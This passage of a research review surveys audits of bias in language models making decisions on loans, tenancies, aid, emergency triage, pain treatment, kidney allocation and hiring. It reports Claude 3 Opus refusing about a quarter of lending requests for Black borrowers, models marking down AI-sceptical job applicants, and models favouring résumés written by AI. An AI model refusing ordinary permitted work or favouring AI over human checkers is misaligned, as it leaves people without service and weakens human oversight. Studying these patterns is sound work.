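| Race stated, with an instruction to "use no bias" | none detectable | 14 |

Hispanic applicants also did worse than White applicants, but the gap was smaller than for Black applicants. GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate was 1.6 percentage points lower for 70-year-olds than for 30-year-olds, and it quoted the older applicants interest rates 17 basis points higher. It showed no significant difference between men and women, although models often favor women in hiring tests.

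The researchers repeated the experiment with seven more models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, but approvals varied more. GPT-4 and the larger Llama 3 model showed no significant penalty, and the smaller Llama 3 approved everybody, so it could not show a gap. Claude 3 Opus, the more advanced Anthropic model, had an approval rate 9.8 percentage points lower for Black applicants. It also gave a usable answer to only 74% of requests describing a Black borrower, compared with nearly all of those describing a White borrower. Its refusals often stated that lenders should not consider race. Although these refusals looked like a safeguard, they would have left a bank that had automated its decisions with no answer for about a quarter of its Black applicants.

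#### How large are these gaps next to those of human lenders?

The economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that the risk factors in applicants' files explain most of the racial gap in denials by American lenders. The remaining gap was 1 to 2 percentage points, and risk factors missing from their data explained at least some of it. GPT-4 Turbo's gap was at least four times as large as this remaining gap when the application stated race, and about the same size when only a name signalled race. American lenders collect data on race but are not allowed to use it in the decision, so a lender that followed the rules would keep an applicant's stated race out of the prompt, but names are harder to keep out, especially in customer service.

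Bowen and colleagues also asked whether the higher rates might reflect real differences in risk. They matched 1,000 approved loans to records from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. The records include borrowers' true credit scores and whether they later fell behind on payments. When GPT-4 Turbo did not have the borrower's race, the rates it recommended tracked those of real lenders and predicted late payment. It recommended rates 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers, but nearly all of that gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for credit score, debts and the size of the loan relative to the property's value.

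Bowen and colleagues then told the model each borrower's true race, and the gap rose to 68 basis points. According to their slides for a January 2026 conference, 43 basis points of that gap remained after the same adjustment for borrowers' finances, compared with about 3 for real lenders.

The data are too thin to support Bowen and colleagues' further argument that the penalty is probably unprofitable because Black borrowers were no more likely to pay late. The estimated difference in late payment was 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.2, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −7 to +9 points. That range is very wide, given that about one borrower in ten paid late.

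#### The one-line fix

The researchers then added one sentence before each question: "You should use no bias in making this decision." The approval gap disappeared at every credit score level, and the gap in interest rates fell by about 60%, from 35 to 14 basis points. The sentence also lowered White applicants' rates by about 11 basis points, so a lender that added it would change its prices as well as reduce the disparity.

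A more legalistic sentence, which told the model to comply with fair-lending law, worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap. Both tests of wording used only GPT-4 Turbo, and neither shows why the approval gap was easier to remove. The reason may be that a choice among fifteen interest rates reveals small differences that a yes-or-no answer hides.

### Why do the credit tests disagree?

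Tamkin and colleagues found an advantage for Black applicants, while Bowen and colleagues found a penalty. Tamkin and colleagues' average over 70 questions is unlikely to mask a penalty in the nine about credit, because the score for Black people was positive on almost every question. Layout does not seem to explain the difference between the two results either. Bowen and colleagues presented each application as a list, but when Tamkin and colleagues turned their questions into bulleted lists, the advantage shrank without reversing.

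The studies tested different models, which may explain part of the disagreement. But Bowen and colleagues found penalties in Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, which are from the generation of Anthropic models after Claude 2.0. Either the direction of bias in Anthropic's models changed within a year, or the two tasks led to different behaviour.

A third study makes the second explanation more plausible. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) tested five models that anyone can download and run, which banks may prefer because customer data stays on their own computers. They simulated 197 mortgage applicants using statistics from real applications. One prompt gave only the applicant's credit score and race. A fuller prompt added age, income, loan amount, debts and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. The table shows how much higher, in basis points,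 each model set interest rates for Black applicants on average. A minus sign means the rates were lower.

| Model | Credit score and race only | Full financial profile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +59 | +5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +13 | +32 |
| Mistral v0.3 | +20 | +14 |
| Command R | −97 | +23 |
| Command R+ | +10 | +16 |

Command R favoured Black applicants by almost a percentage point on the short prompt but penalised them on the long one. More information reduced the gap in two of the other models and increased it in the remaining two. With the full profile, all five models set higher interest rates for Black applicants, as did the models in the mortgage study by Bowen and colleagues. Four of these five gaps are larger than the extra 7 to 8 basis points that minority borrowers pay in the real market after adjustment for risk, according to studies that Cook and Kazinnik cite.

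The results depended on the question asked as well as the information given. On the short prompt, Mistral leaned more towards approving Black applicants with low credit scores than White applicants with low scores, but it quoted the Black applicants higher interest rates. An audit of only approvals or only rates would have missed that the bias ran in both directions.

The race assigned to the loan officer in the prompt also affected what Mistral charged. When Cook and Kazinnik used the short prompt and told Mistral it was a White loan officer, it charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than White applicants. When they told it that it was a Black loan officer, it charged Black applicants 37 basis points less than White applicants. With the full profile, it charged Black applicants more in both roles, by 14 basis points as a White officer and 7 as a Black officer.

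The direction of bias in credit decisions therefore depends on the model, the facts it receives and the exact question it is asked. No study has varied all three together with race. A bank cannot infer from a published result how its own system will behave.

The most recent evidence on lending shows no clear penalty, but it comes from a less demanding test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 12 consumer credit files under 40 different names. The models approved 56% of the applications, and no difference between racial groups or between men and women was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Ratings slightly favoured Black applicants. When the models ranked loan applicants side by side, the researchers could rule out only penalties larger than 0.13 rank positions, about twice the size they had aimed to exclude.

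Bowen and colleagues found that names had only a small effect on GPT-4 Turbo too. The large gaps appeared when the application stated race and the loan was risky. Vohra and Ravikiran did not state race, so their results do not show that newer models have lost this bias.

### Choosing between two people

A lender can judge each applicant separately, but a landlord with one flat has to choose between applicants. Rozado (2026) examined such choices in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York. He gave 20 models pairs of documents, each describing one person, and had them pick one of the two people. In 12 scenarios, the person chosen received something good, such as a tenancy, a mortgage, asylum or a promotion. In the other 12, the person chosen suffered something bad, such as a layoff, an eviction or deportation. As in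 his hiring study, each pair appeared twice, with the gender or ethnicity labels swapped the second time.

In the favourable scenarios, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of about 24,000 decisions. The preference was significant in ten of the 12 scenarios, including the tenancy, the mortgage and the asylum claim, but not in two medical scenarios.

In the unfavourable scenarios, the models chose the man 51.3% of the time, close to an even split. The only scenario with a significant difference was a quarrel between partners, in which the models blamed the man more often.

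A general preference for women does not easily explain this contrast, because it should also have protected them from layoffs and evictions. The contrast suggests that the wording of a decision can change who benefits. A landlord who must evict one of two tenants could ask a model which should stay or which should go. The decision is the same, but women had an advantage in scenarios resembling the first question and almost none in those resembling the second. Rozado's data do not directly test the effect of wording, because he used different documents for the two sets of scenarios.

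Ethnicity had very little effect. In the favourable scenarios, most models showed no significant difference. When Rozado pooled the results for all models, he found that they chose White candidates slightly less often, but the association was tiny (0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1). In the unfavourable scenarios, he found no significant differences.

He then removed the explicit gender and ethnicity fields but left the names. Removing the gender field lowered the share of women chosen in favourable scenarios only from 56.4% to 54.1%, presumably because the names still revealed gender. The small disadvantage for White candidates disappeared without the ethnicity field. Rozado recommends hiding such cues from the model but continuing to monitor outcomes by group.

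#### Why the order of the list matters

The models chose the candidate listed first in 57.2% of the favourable decisions. This preference is about as large as the preference for women, and the two can add up. If they operate independently, a man compared with a woman would win about 51% of the time when listed first and about 37% when listed second. Being listed first would therefore raise his chances by 14 percentage points, enough to cancel the disadvantage of being a man.

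Researchers can swap the order of applicants in half of their trials, but a real applicant is listed only once. People applying for a flat don't know where they were on the list, and list position is not a protected characteristic under discrimination law.

If a letting agency always lists applicants alphabetically, the order effect puts people whose surnames come late in the alphabet at a small disadvantage every time they apply. Surnames differ between ethnic groups, so this seemingly neutral rule could disadvantage some groups more than others. An agency could ask the model twice, reversing the order the second time, and treat the candidates as tied if the answer changes. The order effect was much weaker or absent in unfavourable scenarios, such as evictions, so testing only those could miss a bias in how the model chooses tenants.

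Some of Rozado's scenarios are artificial, because officials do not normally choose between two asylum seekers, and a bank can lend to both applicants or neither. A forced choice magnifies slight preferences, as it did in his hiring study, so the 56.4% figure is probably a poor guide to how a model would judge each asylum claim or mortgage application on its own merits. It is more informative about tenancies, where applicants compete for a single flat.

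### Aid, benefits and immigration

Researchers have studied public benefits far less than jobs or loans. The closest large test, *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), concerns charity. It had 14 models assess appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. Lukk wrote the appeals by hand, modelled them on about 1.3 million campaigns from the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, and varied the names to signal race and sex. The models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among the claimants.

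Which racial groups did better depended on whether claimants were rated individually or ranked against each other. In individual ratings, Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants scored 0.05 to 0.09 points above White claimants. In rankings, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below White claimants, and Black claimants placed no differently from them. All of these effects are small. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's appeals on five newer models, their estimates had the same signs but were too imprecise to confirm either effect. They found no such reversal in hiring, lending or medical triage.

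Models divided money more equally when the test was obvious. Most gave everyone the same amount almost every time when the appeals were identical except for the names. When the appeals told different stories, equal splits became rare, and the average gap rose from $36 to $121 between White claimants and other groups and from $25 to $102 between men and women. Lukk concludes that tests with identical applications understate the disparities.

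Some of that rise may be due to chance. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random differences could not cancel out. Different stories also create random differences that equal splits do not. Comparing invented groups that differ in nothing relevant, as Vohra and Ravikiran did in their rankings, would show how much of the $121 came from chance.

The cause of a claimant's hardship mattered much more than race or sex. Each appeal had five versions that differed in the cause given. In one of the rent appeals, the claimant gave no reason, had lost a job because of weak sales, had quit to look for something better, had been fired for drinking, or had been fired for drinking and was now in treatment. Claimants whose hardship was caused by outside circumstances received $469 more on average than those who had caused it through an ordinary choice. The latter group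 received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as alcoholism. Mentioning treatment or a similar remedy added $795.

In surveys, the public in Western countries judges welfare claimants in much the same way, and the largest models in the test tended to follow this pattern most closely. That could be a serious fault in a model used by a benefits office. Some programmes do take blame into account, such as American unemployment insurance, which generally excludes people who quit without good cause. But if a rent subsidy depends only on income, a model that gave less to people with a history of drinking would break the programme's rules. As with Duke Power's diploma requirement, a test that changes only race or sex would not detect this.

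Housing officials also have to decide which homeless households to help first. *Street-Level AI* (2025) describes how American services use short questionnaires about housing history, health and social support for this, while caseworkers keep wide discretion over the result. Much of what a model would have to judge isn't in the questionnaire, and caseworkers learn it in person.

*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) reports a choice experiment on immigration in which GPT models slightly preferred female applicants, as people do, and favoured applicants from Germany and France over those from Poland. When asked about its criteria, GPT-3.5 answered that country of origin generally mattered less than education or skills. The finding on nationality is harder to interpret than one on race, because immigration law often treats nationalities differently on purpose. A preference for Germans over Poles would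 be improper under rules that treat all EU citizens alike, but treating two nationalities differently could be lawful where the visa rules distinguish between them.

None of these experiments gave a model a real benefit claim along with the eligibility rules an official would have to apply. Tamkin and colleagues included one invented question about welfare benefits, Rozado had models choose between two people seeking asylum, and Lukk studied requests to donors. Lukk notes that research on how language models allocate resources has focused on employment and neglected other settings.

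The characteristics most likely to matter in a benefits office are the least studied. Tamkin and colleagues did not vary health, religion or income, and Lukk did not vary age or disability. A caseworker might also use a model only to summarise a long file and then decide alone. A test that counts the model's approvals and refusals would miss a summary that made one claimant's needs sound less severe than another's.

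## Do models triage and treat patients differently by who they are?

Unlike a lender, a doctor sometimes should take a person's sex into account. A patient's sex affects whether abdominal pain could come from a pregnancy, and age affects how worrying a fainting spell is. Researchers can still change one attribute in a patient's file to see whether it changes the decision, but a change does not prove that the decision was wrong. To judge that, they need a reference answer, meaning the care that the patient's condition calls for.

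*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) varied single details in emergency cases and recorded how often a model changed the urgency level. When the file included a recent hospital stay, one model with extra training for the task changed the level in 6.8% of cases, mostly to a more urgent one. That may be medically sound, because someone just out of hospital may be sicker than they look. When the file included commercial insurance, the same model changed the level in 8.5% of cases, nearly always to a less urgent one, and there is no obvious medical reason for that.

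A model can also be wrong about which attributes matter. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), models acting as scheduling agents assigned appointments for gynaecology and breast care. Transgender men can need these services for the same anatomical reasons as other people born female, but the models appeared to rely on stereotypes about who needs them. One model, Grok 3 mini, showed no significant bias.

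Experts often disagree about the correct decision. When they reviewed Morla and colleagues' test profiles, agreement was 92% in lending and 88% in hiring, but only 67% in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. A clinician rejected three of the profiles labelled as clear refusals, because triage sets the order in which patients are seen, and nobody is turned away.

### One patient, two labels

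The most common triage system in American emergency departments is the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (needs resuscitation) to level 5 (not urgent). The patient below is invented, but the file uses the format from *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of five models.

Robert, a 67-year-old man, has chest pain. His heart rate is 96, his blood pressure is 148/88 and his oxygen level is 97%. He takes medication for high blood pressure. A second file is identical except that the patient is Linda, a 67-year-old woman. The model gives Robert triage level 2, which means he should see a doctor very soon, and gives Linda level 3, which means she can wait.

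The researcher first repeats both requests. If Robert keeps getting level 2 and Linda keeps getting level 3, the label caused the difference. The researcher then compares both answers with the reference answer. If the reference answer is level 2, the model has under-triaged Linda. If she is having a heart attack, her heart muscle will be dying while she waits for treatment.

If the reference answer is level 3, the model has over-triaged Robert. He takes a bed that a sicker patient may need, and he may have scans or invasive tests that carry risks and cannot help him. The swap alone does not show which of these two situations has occurred.

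### Race, housing, income and sexual identity

Zack and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 in four medical uses: teaching, diagnosis, treatment planning and the assessment of patients. They found that it misjudged how common conditions are in different groups and wrote stereotyped case histories, as Young and Matthews (2026) recount in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

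Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social or demographic description. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a paper on the use of AI in hospitals, summarises the results. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the comparison group. The largest effect was on LGBTQIA+ patients, for whom the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as for other groups. The models also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients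 than for those with low or middle incomes. The pattern held in all nine models and after correction for the number of comparisons. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences.

Most of these differences are towards more care, which can also harm patients. An unnecessary invasive procedure can cause bleeding or infection. A mental health assessment for a gay man with stomach pain takes up his time and may lead doctors to look for a psychological cause when he has appendicitis. The amount of harm depends on the underlying referral rate, because a sevenfold increase could raise the share of patients referred from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%.

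The imaging result is also ambiguous because the models may have ordered scans that rich patients did not need or withheld scans that poorer patients needed. Telling which happened requires a reference answer for each case.

Other studies also suggest that a patient's social circumstances can matter more than race. Young and Matthews cite an audit that compared changes in triage priority with the patients' later outcomes. It found harmful changes after mentions of psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, age or frequent visits, but not after mentions of race, language or insurance. The insurance result conflicts with the 8.5% figure above, though that figure counts every change, harmful or not. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that sex, ethnicity, income and insurance affected the answers more often than education did. One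 of them, Qwen, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and judged that women needed less pain medication.

*Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, Mount Sinai's press release about the study by Omar and colleagues, says the team plans to simulate multistep conversations and run trials in hospitals. These tests would be closer to practice, where a doctor can ask another question before acting on a label.

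### Men and women in the emergency department

For *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews used records of real visits to a Boston hospital. They added an invented first name to each record, then made a second version with the patient's sex switched and a new first name typical of the same race. Each model assigned an urgency level to both versions of 9,346 cases.

The table gives percentages of pairs. The middle three columns follow from the published rates and ratios. A positive net figure means the woman got the less urgent level more often than the man. "n.s." marks a net figure that is not significantly different from zero.

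| Model | Level changed | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent | Net | Level changed with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0 | 8.2 | 3.8 | +4.4 | 11.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 | +1.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9 | 5.2 | 4.7 | +0.5 n.s. | 4.8 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7 | 6.1 | 6.6 | −0.5 n.s. | 13.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8 | 21.0 | 22.8 | −1.8 | 63.5 |

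Young and Matthews decided in advance that a model would count as sensitive to gender if its answer changed in more than 5% of pairs, and all five models exceeded that threshold. But the last column shows that DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed their answers about as often, or more often, once the researchers had removed the name, age and sex, which should have made the two files in each pair identical. Most of the changes in those three models may therefore be noise rather than sensitivity to gender. The researchers measured noise directly only for Gemini, by sending it the same file twice, and 2 of 499 answers changed.

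The direction of the changes is better evidence, because noise should hurt men and women equally. DeepSeek disadvantaged the woman about twice as often as the man, and this imbalance disappeared when the files no longer mentioned sex, name or age. When only the words for sex changed and the name stayed the same, DeepSeek still disadvantaged the woman 1.57 times as often as the man.

An earlier study of more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux found that a model gave less urgent scores about 2.1% more often when the patient was a woman. Young and Matthews describe their effect as substantially larger, but they compare the Bordeaux figure with ratios between the sexes. If the Bordeaux figure is in percentage points, the net column is the fairer comparison, and there Gemini's effect is close to the Bordeaux result and DeepSeek's is about twice as large.

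The bias was strongest for chest pain, where DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Gemini's ratio was almost 5 to 1. Doctors have made the same mistake. Women with heart attacks have waited longer for evaluation and received less aggressive treatment, and women under 50 died in hospital more than twice as often as men of the same age. Gemini's bias, however, was concentrated among older women and absent in patients under 45, so the model did not simply reproduce the human pattern.

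Language models may associate heart disease with men. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* found that 90% of the patients were men in 1,000 heart failure cases written by GPT-4, although men make up about half of real patients. GPT-4o still overrepresented men in 73% of the conditions tested. This association might well lead a model to treat a woman's chest pain as less serious, but the triage bias appeared in different models, so the connection is a guess.

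A patient's race can change how a model responds to the patient's sex. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested emergency triage with combinations of race and sex and found gaps between particular combinations. The preliminary version, *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), describes 12 versions of each record, covering two sexes and six racial groups. In *EQUITRIAGE*, DeepSeek's ratio against women was highest among Hispanic patients, at 2.8 to 1, and lowest among Black patients, at 1.9 to 1.

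All five models also made errors unrelated to sex. Gemini was the most accurate, yet its triage level matched the hospital's in only 44% of cases. The hospital had put 16.8% of the sampled patients in level 1, while Gemini put 1.6% there. Gemini moved most of the hospital's other level 1 patients, for whom a delay was most dangerous, to level 2. The hospital's levels are not a perfect reference, since staff can share the biases under study. Staff also saw how the patients looked, breathed and walked, which the files left out.

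### Why the tests on pain found almost nothing

Doctors have no objective measure of pain, so they judge it from what patients say and do. In one emergency department, 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores received an opioid. In a study by Hoffman and colleagues that Young and Matthews cite, half of the White medical students and residents believed false claims about how Black and White bodies differ. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower.

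Young and Matthews looked for the same biases in 17 recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They ran some models with and without extended reasoning, for 24 configurations in all. The models assessed 50 cases written by clinicians and six written by the researchers. The researchers presented each case with patients of four races and both sexes, and either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them with a name. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended treatment.

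None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the clinician-written cases, they could rule out differences in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point. When they corrected only for the comparisons within each model's test, six differences remained significant, all favouring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek with extended reasoning offered an opioid to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

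The result on opioids is weaker than the one on pain ratings. In the clinician-written cases, nine of the 17 configurations tested offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly offer one more often to anyone else. Elsewhere, the data could not always rule out gaps of 10 percentage points or more.

The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's race or sex did. One model gave the White man the high dose in 6% of its answers, and another did so in 93%. The clinician who wrote the cases had recommended the low dose every time, though a higher dose can be right for some patients. The models' answers matched that recommendation between 5% and 85% of the time. A hospital could therefore pass every test of equal treatment and still give all its patients the wrong dose, which can stop their breathing if it is too high or leave them in pain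 if it is too low.

A test can miss bias if the patient's file already contains the answer. In the pilot, two of the four models repeated the patient's own pain rating every time the file stated it, so those answers could not reveal whether the models would judge pain differently by race or sex from the symptoms alone. Young and Matthews removed the patients' ratings from the files before the main tests.

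Earlier work on pain fits the idea that models have changed. GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate today's post-training, treated patients differently by race and sex. A separate team later tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases with every combination of race and sex, and found no effect on pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial differences in triage. But they used only 12 emergency cases, and their test of side-by-side rankings could miss a penalty of up to about 0.23 positions. Rozado found no significant preference for women in two medical scenarios, one about triage and the other about transplants.

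These null results conflict less with the study by Omar and colleagues than they seem to. The pain study varied only race and sex, while some of the largest effects in the earlier study came from sexual identity and income. The small differences by race are in the same direction in both studies. When the file stated race, 15 of the 17 configurations tested on the clinician-written cases rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients', though typically by 0.03 points.

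### Scarce organs and the value of a life

Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, used real American transplant records to see whom models would choose when only one patient could receive a kidney. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro 20 cases, each with one kidney and 15 candidates of compatible blood type, height and weight.

When the files lacked those medical details, Claude and GPT-4o chose women more often than their share of the candidates, while Gemini chose men more often. With the details included, all three models' choices came closer to the actual shares. Claude and GPT-4o chose ethnic minority candidates disproportionately often when the details were missing, while Gemini did so when they were included.

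These disparities do not establish discrimination. The candidates also differed in waiting time and home state, and the researchers did not vary sex or ethnicity while keeping everything else the same. In one case, Claude and Gemini seemed to favour people who lived near the donor, which would help whichever group lived there. The results also depended on the task. Without the medical details, Gemini put fewer Black candidates first when choosing one person, but ranked more of them near the top when ordering the whole list.

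The models also performed poorly on the more basic task of deciding whether a kidney suited a patient. When the prompt gave no criteria, about a third of the pairs that Claude approved failed the researchers' tests of height, weight and blood type. Stating the criteria raised the three models' accuracy from 69–78% to 80–88%.

Doctors can determine which patients are compatible with a kidney, but there may be no right answer about which of those patients should get it. They can try to save the most years of life, give everyone an equal chance, or help the sickest first, and the choice of principle can change who gets the kidney. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) cites controlled experiments in which people often disagreed and hesitated over such choices. If a model's choices differ from those of one group of people, they may therefore reflect a different principle, and researchers have to specify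 which principle they are judging by before they can call a choice an error.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose repeatedly between two outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries. They then calculated how many lives in one country a model treated as worth one life in another. The results implied that models valued lives in some countries more than in others. Critics object that such answers are unstable, and that a model made to choose will produce a ranking even if it has no settled preference. The questions also contained no diagnosis, prognosis or treatment, so the results are weak evidence of which patient a model would send to a doctor first.

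## Do models treat people differently for their political views?

Many experiments have varied an applicant's race or sex, but very few have varied the applicant's politics. Most research on politics and language models examines what the models write about political questions, which doesn't show how a model would treat a Republican or a socialist who applied for a job. The published evidence falls into four kinds, and each supports a different conclusion.

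| What researchers do | What a difference can show |
|---|---|
| Change the political views in an application and nothing else | The model discriminates by political view in that decision |
| Attach different party labels to the same text and have the model judge the text | The label changes how the model interprets the text |
| Ask the model political questions | The model's answers lean one way when asked like that |
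| Compare how the model handles political requests from opposing sides | The model serves one side better than the other |

Only experiments that change the application itself can establish discrimination in an allocation decision. The rest can suggest where to look for it.

### Party membership on a résumé

The main direct test is *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob and colleagues, 2023), which used 334 real résumés from information technology, teaching and construction. The researchers made four versions of each résumé, with names typical of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They added a sentence to some copies stating that the applicant was proud to support the Democratic Party through volunteer work, and added the same sentence about the Republican Party to others.

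Each model then had to answer yes or no to whether the résumé was appropriate for a given job category. The true positive rate is how often the model answered yes for résumés that really came from that category. The party gap is the difference in this rate between Democrats and Republicans. A person's party doesn't change which job category their résumé belongs to, so an employer could hardly defend a gap as a judgement of merit.

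The table shows the size of the gap in percentage points, without its direction. "n.s." marks a gap that is not statistically significant.

| Model | Information technology | Teaching | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 47.1 | 38.7 | 33.9 |
| Claude 2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Bard | 1.6 n.s. | 7.4 n.s. | 1.5 n.s. |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.4 n.s. | 3.9 n.s. | 6.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 n.s. | 1.0 n.s. | 0.9 n.s. |

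Claude v1, an early Anthropic model, favoured Democrats. When the researchers extended the test to 24 occupations, its party gap was significant in 23 of them and averaged 33 points. The largest gap was 47 points, for accountants. GPT-3.5 favoured Democrats only for teaching, by 30 points. Google's Bard had a significant gap in four of the 24 occupations, when about one would be expected by chance.

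These gaps are far larger than most of the gaps by race and sex in hiring tests. Gao and colleagues' audit of fourteen models found no gap by race or sex of six points or more, but it concerned interviews, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Claude v1 itself showed no significant gap by race or sex in any of the 24 occupations. So a model can pass the usual tests for discrimination and still treat supporters of two parties very differently.

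Veldanda and colleagues also added an equal-opportunity statement to the prompt. It nearly removed Claude v1's bias against pregnant applicants, whose disadvantage in information technology fell from 28 points to 2, but the party gap there stayed at 48 points. Across all the résumés, including those from the other two occupations, the party gap in the share judged suitable for information technology rose from 22 points to 42. Equal-opportunity statements usually name characteristics such as race and sex rather than party, which may be why this one did not reduce the party gap.

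Having each model summarise the résumés and then judge its own summaries seemed to reduce the bias, and no party gap was significant. One reason is that most summaries left out the applicant's party. Claude v1 kept it in between 18% and 38% of summaries, depending on the occupation and the applicant's name, and GPT-3.5 kept it in at most 13%. The researchers found little bias even among summaries that kept such details, but this comparison used fewer résumés.

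To look for reasons behind the bias, the researchers used Alpaca, a small model whose word probabilities they could inspect. They gave it the opening of a rejection and had it continue with words that were much more probable when the résumé mentioned the Republican Party than when it did not. Some continuations gave party membership as the reason for the rejection and described it as a possible conflict of interest. The result shows that Alpaca associated the party with rejection. It does not show that this association determined the model's earlier yes-or-no answers, because the prompt had already stated that the applicant was unsuitable and the method selects unusual words.

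The experiment has other limits. The published comparison is between Democrats and Republicans and leaves out applicants who mentioned no party, so it cannot show whether Claude v1 penalised Republicans, rewarded Democrats or marked both down by different amounts. The researchers indicated party with one blunt sentence. They acknowledge that few people write anything like it on a résumé, though an employer might find the same information on social media. The models also judged only whether a résumé suited an occupation and did not choose whom to interview.

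All these models are now obsolete, and the gap between Claude v1 and Claude 2 shows how much the result can change from one model to the next. Few if any published studies have repeated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, or tested whether models favour Democrats or Republicans when an application for a loan, a grant or a scholarship states the applicant's party.

### Applicants who are sceptical about AI

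In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that screen job applicants mark people down for another kind of opinion, scepticism about AI. They used the same public collection of résumés as Veldanda and colleagues, and kept 566 that had a personal introduction and did not mention AI.

A language model rewrote each introduction in four ways. The trusting version expressed strong confidence in AI and favoured using it more widely. The sceptical version described someone who knew AI well but insisted on checking its output and leaving decisions to people. The neutral version treated AI as a practical tool. The fourth version did not mention AI and stressed communication and reliability. The researchers kept the tone professional so that the sceptic would not lose just for sounding hostile.

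Seven models then chose between two versions of the same résumé, seeing each pair in both orders. Each score below is the percentage of comparisons that the first-named version won minus the percentage it lost. Zero means no preference, and a negative score means the other version won more often.

| Model | Trusting against sceptical | No mention of AI against sceptical | Trusting against neutral |
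|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +50.7 | +9.4 | +15.2 |
| GPT-4o | +80.7 | +12.9 | +36.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +54.6 | +54.2 | +5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +55.7 | +58.3 | −34.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +42.0 | +6.2 | +2.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | +45.2 | +61.8 | −2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +52.7 | +21.2 | +15.9 |

The sceptical version did worse in every model, whichever version it competed with. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a score of 61.8 means the applicant who never mentioned AI beat the sceptic about 81% of the time, if there were no ties. A preference for technical skills does not easily explain this, because the sceptic had described experience with AI and the rival had not. Enthusiasm did not always help either, since Gemini 3 Flash preferred the neutral applicant to the trusting one by a wide margin.

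The models often explained their choices by describing the other applicant as more "efficient" or "strategic". Some employers would agree, and an applicant's attitude to AI may be relevant to a job that involves it. But for jobs such as chef, where the relevance is much harder to see, the models also favoured introductions that mentioned AI over those that did not.

The experiment does not fully separate an opinion about AI from a cautious manner, because Mao and colleagues did not include an applicant who was equally careful about something else, such as financial forecasts. If that applicant lost just as often, the models would be penalising caution in general. The forced choices probably also magnified small preferences, as in Rozado's hiring study. When Mao and colleagues compared different candidates, qualifications limited how much the attitude to AI mattered.

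They then simulated what might happen to a company that hired this way. GPT-4o played the members of company boards, with everyone on a board sharing the same attitude to AI. The boards voted on 154 business proposals, some of which had a fatal flaw. Boards that trusted AI approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals and sceptical boards approved 14.9%, while both approved 97.5% of the sound ones. Real directors may not behave like GPT-4o following an instruction to trust AI, so this is weak evidence about real companies. But it illustrates how screening out sceptics could remove people who would have caught mistakes.

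Models can also favour applications based on who or what wrote them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) finds that models prefer résumés they wrote. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that they favour particular models' writing regardless of the candidate's quality.

### The same sentence under different party labels

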